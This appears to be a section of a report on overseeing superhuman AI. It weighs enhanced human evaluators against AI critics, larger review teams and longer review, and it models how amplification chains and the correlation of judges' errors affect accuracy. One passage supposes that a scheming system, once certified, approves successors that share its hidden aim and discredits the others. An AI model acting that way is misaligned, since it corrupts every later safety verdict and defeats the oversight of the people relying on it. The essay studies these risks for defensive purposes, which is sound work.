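Enhanced evaluators might have AI help in judging far superhuman systems. Each system they found trustworthy could help them check a stronger one, as in the nested oversight that Engels and colleagues modelled. The gain in intelligence would then only need to be large enough for them to check the first system.

Christiano's work on amplification is the best-known version of this idea. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique, summarises the procedure:

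1. A person works on a problem with the help of many copies of a simple AI system.
2. Developers train a new system to do what the person and the copies did together, but faster.
3. The person works with many copies of the new system, and the developers repeat the process.

This method trains AI systems, but a laboratory could certify them in a similar sequence. A person takes part in every round and has better help each time.

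Christiano's hope depends on what he calls universality, roughly the idea that a reasoner above some minimum level can reach any higher level with enough careful work. Similarly, a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory. If human reasoning has such a threshold, a few IQ points could be decisive for evaluators just below it. Enhancement would add much less for evaluators already above it, who would need more time and better help.

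In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) considered amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had described, though it was part of his own plan. Yudkowsky wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could not see any concrete version of it in which all the parts worked at once.

By the formula above, the evaluator's accuracy holds up only if help from each certified system raises their ability as fast as the work gets harder to judge. Suppose the first system's work has a difficulty of 4, and each generation's work is 2 SD harder than the last. If each system's help also adds 2 SD to the evaluator's ability, an evaluator who starts at 5 keeps an 82% chance of judging correctly. If the help adds only 1.5 SD, that chance falls to 68% for the second generation, 50% for the third, 32% for the fourth and 18% for the fifth, which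 is no better than an ordinary evaluator's chance with the first.

Even an 82% chance of a correct verdict at every step would be far too low, because five verdicts in a row would be correct only 37% of the time. For a 99% chance at each step, the work's difficulty has to be about 3 SD below the evaluator's ability. An evaluator at 5 SD could start with a system whose work has a difficulty of 2 SD, while one at 3 SD would have to start at 0. Enhancement lets the chain start with a more capable system, but the chain can still weaken later.

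Evidence is mixed on whether help from certified systems keeps up with the difficulty of overseeing stronger ones. More capable judges did better in Engels and colleagues' debates, so each certified system might make a better judge than the last. But Elasky and colleagues note that success rates in all four of the Engels team's oversight games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

These calculations understate the damage a mistaken certificate would do, because they treat each verdict as a separate chance of failure. A scheming system that passed would help judge its successors. It could approve those that shared its hidden aim and find convincing faults in the rest. Every later certificate would then be worthless, although the evaluators might feel more confident with each one.

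An honest system could also misjudge whether its successor can be trusted. Even if it checked experiments on existing models well, it might not be able to assess a conceptual argument about a model ten times larger. The laboratory can test it only on questions people have already thought to ask, and a stronger generation will raise new ones. Smaller steps between generations would make such surprises less likely, but would require more certificates.

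Another weak link, which Yudkowsky has pointed out, is that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned itself. A thousand copies might each do a small, harmless piece of a calculation without being told what the result was for. An evaluator who certified one copy would learn little about what the thousand do together, and would have to examine the combined system as well.

Enhanced evaluators would be most valuable at the first link of the chain, because every later verdict depends on it. Without a pause, ordinary people would start the chain long before any enhanced evaluator was old enough to work. The enhanced evaluators would then have to determine whether the chain's first certificates were sound. After a long pause, they could judge the first system themselves, and its work would be no harder to check than when the pause began.

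## AI critics, teams and longer review compared with smarter evaluators

A laboratory that wants fewer false acceptances can give its present staff AI critics, more colleagues or more time. These options are cheaper and much faster to arrange than enhancement, which would take twenty years to produce more intelligent evaluators. The case for enhancement therefore depends on what it would add to these methods.

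### What AI critics catch

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs, then asked both CriticGPT and other programmers from the same pool to review the code. The programmers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review, but CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs. It also reported more bugs that did not exist. When programmers edited CriticGPT's reviews, the edited versions were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs.

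AI reviewers now check whole research papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 systems. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a best detection rate of 72% across eight fields.

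The BMJ's human reviewers found only about 30% of the major errors in their papers, though those were different errors in different papers. AI review is also quicker and cheaper. The slowest system in Zubeldia and colleagues' study took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while reviewers in a trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* spent nearly two hours on each.

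AI reviewers do much worse in some tests. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion, and no system caught more than 27% of the errors. The models were smaller than the best ones in the other studies. Instructions also matter a lot. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detailed instructions on what to check raised one system's success in astrophysics from 29% to 61%, with the same model and tools. The model could run code to check calculations in both cases, but did so only with the detailed instructions.

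Most of the errors in these tests are ones that a reader can locate in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice a missing control or an unjustified interpretation. In Litvak's study, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. The worst flaw in the 60-page argument might also be an omission, such as an explanation that nobody considered.

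### What more reviewers and more time add

If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding an error, and they miss errors independently, all five will miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At least one of them will find it the other 83% of the time.

Enhancing a reviewer looks like an expensive way to get the benefit of adding a second one. By the earlier rough estimate, a reviewer with 30 extra IQ points would find about 48% of the major errors in one of the BMJ papers, compared with 29% for an average reviewer. Two average reviewers working independently would find 49%, and a laboratory could hire them this month.

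But reviewers who trained in the same field tend to miss the same things. In the table, each reviewer still finds 30% of all errors, but there are some errors that no one in the group can find.

| Errors invisible to the whole group | Chance that a reviewer finds any other error | Found by 5 reviewers | Found by 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 40% | 69% | 75% |
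| 50% | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

If half of the errors are invisible to the group, the five reviewers find 49% of errors instead of 83%, and fifteen more reviewers add almost nothing. A more intelligent reviewer who could see some of the invisible errors would help more than any number of extra ordinary reviewers. However, the additional errors that an intelligent reviewer finds might be ones that a second ordinary reviewer would have found anyway. The BMJ experiment cannot settle this because it did not measure the reviewers' intelligence.

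Giving one reviewer more time has a similar limit, because the reviewer has the same blind spots on a second reading. Litvak ran the main AI models on each paper three times, and the repeat runs caught no additional errors. People may do better on a second reading, particularly if they ran out of time on the first. Extra hours should help most with laborious checks, such as rerunning an experiment or tracing numbers to their source, but may not help a reviewer question an assumption that the whole field shares. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people who did further research became more confident even in wrong answers.

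### Whether AI critics share the author's mistakes

Shared blind spots are a particular worry with AI critics because an AI also wrote the work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Even after allowing for accuracy, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

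Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Kohli used a standard formula:

effective number of judges = k/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies did not reliably prevent shared errors, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other AI judges were worth about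 3.5 independent ones.

Most of these models were weak by late-2026 standards, and judging sentences is much simpler than reviewing research. But evidence from papers is similar. The six models in Nguyen and colleagues' study each caught between 33% and 72% of planted errors. Together they caught 83%, compared with the roughly 99% they would have caught if they had missed errors independently.

People's errors may overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six independent ones. However, the study counted the annotators' majority answer as correct, so it could not detect a mistake that most people make.

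An enhanced evaluator might catch errors that AI critics all miss, because the evaluator has not gone through an AI system's training. The next table combines Nguyen and colleagues' results with the estimates of 29% for ordinary reviewers and 48% for enhanced ones. It assumes that people are as likely to find the errors that AI models miss as any others, which favors the human reviewers because some errors are hard for everyone.

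| Who checks the paper | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer alone | 71% |
| Enhanced reviewer alone | 52% |
| Best AI model alone | 28% |
| Best AI model and an ordinary reviewer | 20% |
| Six AI models | 17% |
| Best AI model and an enhanced reviewer | 15% |
| Six AI models and an ordinary reviewer | 12% |
| Six AI models and an enhanced reviewer | 9% |

On these assumptions, adding an enhanced reviewer to the best AI model catches slightly more errors than adding five other models, while adding an ordinary reviewer catches fewer. But once six models have checked the paper, replacing the ordinary reviewer with an enhanced one reduces the share of errors missed by only three percentage points, compared with 19 points when no AI is involved. That is still about a quarter of the errors that would otherwise be missed, which could matter a great deal if one false acceptance might be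 disastrous.

The advantage would shrink if people also miss the errors that AI models miss. These models learn from human writing and, often, from human ratings, so they may have picked up some of the same blind spots.

### How well people use AI advice

A critic's warning is useful only if the evaluator acts on it. In Litvak's study, the most successful system made 512 comments on ten papers. At most 71 of them were needed to identify the planted errors it caught. Many of the others may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but an evaluator would have had to sort through about 50 comments per paper. If a critic catches 71% of errors and the evaluator recognises 70% of its valid warnings, only 50% of the errors end up as objections in the final verdict. If the evaluator recognises 90%, that rises to 64%.

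False alarms make this harder. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false, but the figure for the best AI models' mathematical criticisms was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI judges made many of these rulings and may have missed some false alarms. Users of the public review tool that Nguyen and colleagues studied complained mainly about false alarms and trivial points. Sorting good criticisms from bad seems a natural job for an intelligent evaluator.

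Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give some reason to expect better evaluators to get more from AI. They combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did about 0.46 SD better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result about 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone.

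Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

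The average pattern has held since generative AI arrived. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to combine results from 420 newer papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 SD. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 SD short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the experiments might explain that.

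This is the best evidence for complementarity, the idea that enhancement and AI critics would be more useful together than separately. If enhancement made an evaluator better than the critic at some part of the work, the evaluator might correct the critic's mistakes instead of adding new ones. The benefit could be temporary, because the critics will keep improving. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues expected AI critics to become more intelligent while human intelligence stayed the same. Enhancement would raise human intelligence, but only once and after a long delay.

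The comparison is also between different tasks, so it does not show how a more intelligent person would do on the same task. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely outperform their critic, but they tested only a typical group of contractors. Researchers could measure the effect of intelligence by giving reviewers of differing ability the same AI critic and planting some errors that the critic catches and some that it misses.

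A laboratory may want a person to have the final say even when that person lowers average accuracy, because the AI system might be scheming. Average accuracy measured in experiments with honest systems would not reflect that risk.

### More research than people can read

Anthropic says thousands of automated researchers running in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Suppose 1,000 agents each write one paper a day. An evaluator who spends two hours on each paper can read four a day, so ten enhanced evaluators can read 40, or 4% of the total. If greater intelligence doubled their reading speed, they would read 8%. The most expensive AI reviewer in Zubeldia and colleagues' study could check all 1,000 for about $2,400.

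The evaluators could read a random sample of 40 papers. If 10% of all the papers are unsound, about four in the sample will be, which is enough to warn the laboratory. Sampling is much worse at finding a rare but fatal error. If only one paper contains the error, the sample has a 4% chance of including that paper, and the evaluators would still have to notice the error.

Alternatively, the laboratory could have AI reviewers read the papers first and send its evaluators only the ones that look doubtful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers have a serious flaw, and the AI reviewers flag 71 of those along with 90 sound ones. The evaluators then have 161 papers to read, four times as many as they can manage in a day. The other 29 flawed papers never reach them, so smarter evaluators would not catch those flaws either.

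The laboratory could use both methods and reserve ten of the 40 readings for papers that the AI reviewers passed. On average, the evaluators would then see a flawed paper that the AI reviewers had missed about every three days. This would be too slow to catch most such papers, but each one could reveal a kind of error that the AI reviewers overlook. Recognising the pattern and designing a check for it might be a better use of an enhanced evaluator's time than reading more papers.

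Neither method would reveal a false assumption shared by many of the papers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that a larger body of research leaves more room for such hidden connections. Somebody has to read the overall argument and identify which results it depends on most. A few enhanced evaluators could do that while reading hardly any of the underlying papers, but they would have to rely on AI systems' accounts of the rest.

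### Whether other people could trust enhanced evaluators

If an enhanced evaluator approves the 60-page argument for reasons nobody else at the laboratory can follow, the directors have to decide whether to trust the evaluator, much as they had to decide whether to trust the AI system.

Trusting the evaluator should usually be easier than trusting an AI. The gap in ability is likely to be smaller, and people have long experience of judging one another's honesty and competence. Directors already rely on specialists whose work they cannot follow, and they could test the evaluator on arguments with planted flaws.

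Still, anyone who thinks relying on an AI system is unsafe simply because it is smarter than its users would have to explain why the same objection does not apply to people far smarter than anyone alive today. Enhanced people would share ordinary human motives, which give them a reason to care what happens to other people but do not make them impartial. They might be ambitious or dishonest, or have a stake in the laboratory's success.

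Asking several enhanced evaluators for separate verdicts would help only if they made different mistakes. A clinic might have selected them all with the same genetic score, and they might have learned alignment from the same few experts. They might also share ordinary human biases, since a high IQ gives little protection against myside bias. If their errors were correlated at 0.39, like those of Kohli's AI judges, five of them would be only about as useful as two independent evaluators.

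A laboratory could rely more safely on enhanced evaluators' objections than on their approval, as it could with AI critics, because colleagues can often check whether a flaw is real even if they would never have found it themselves.
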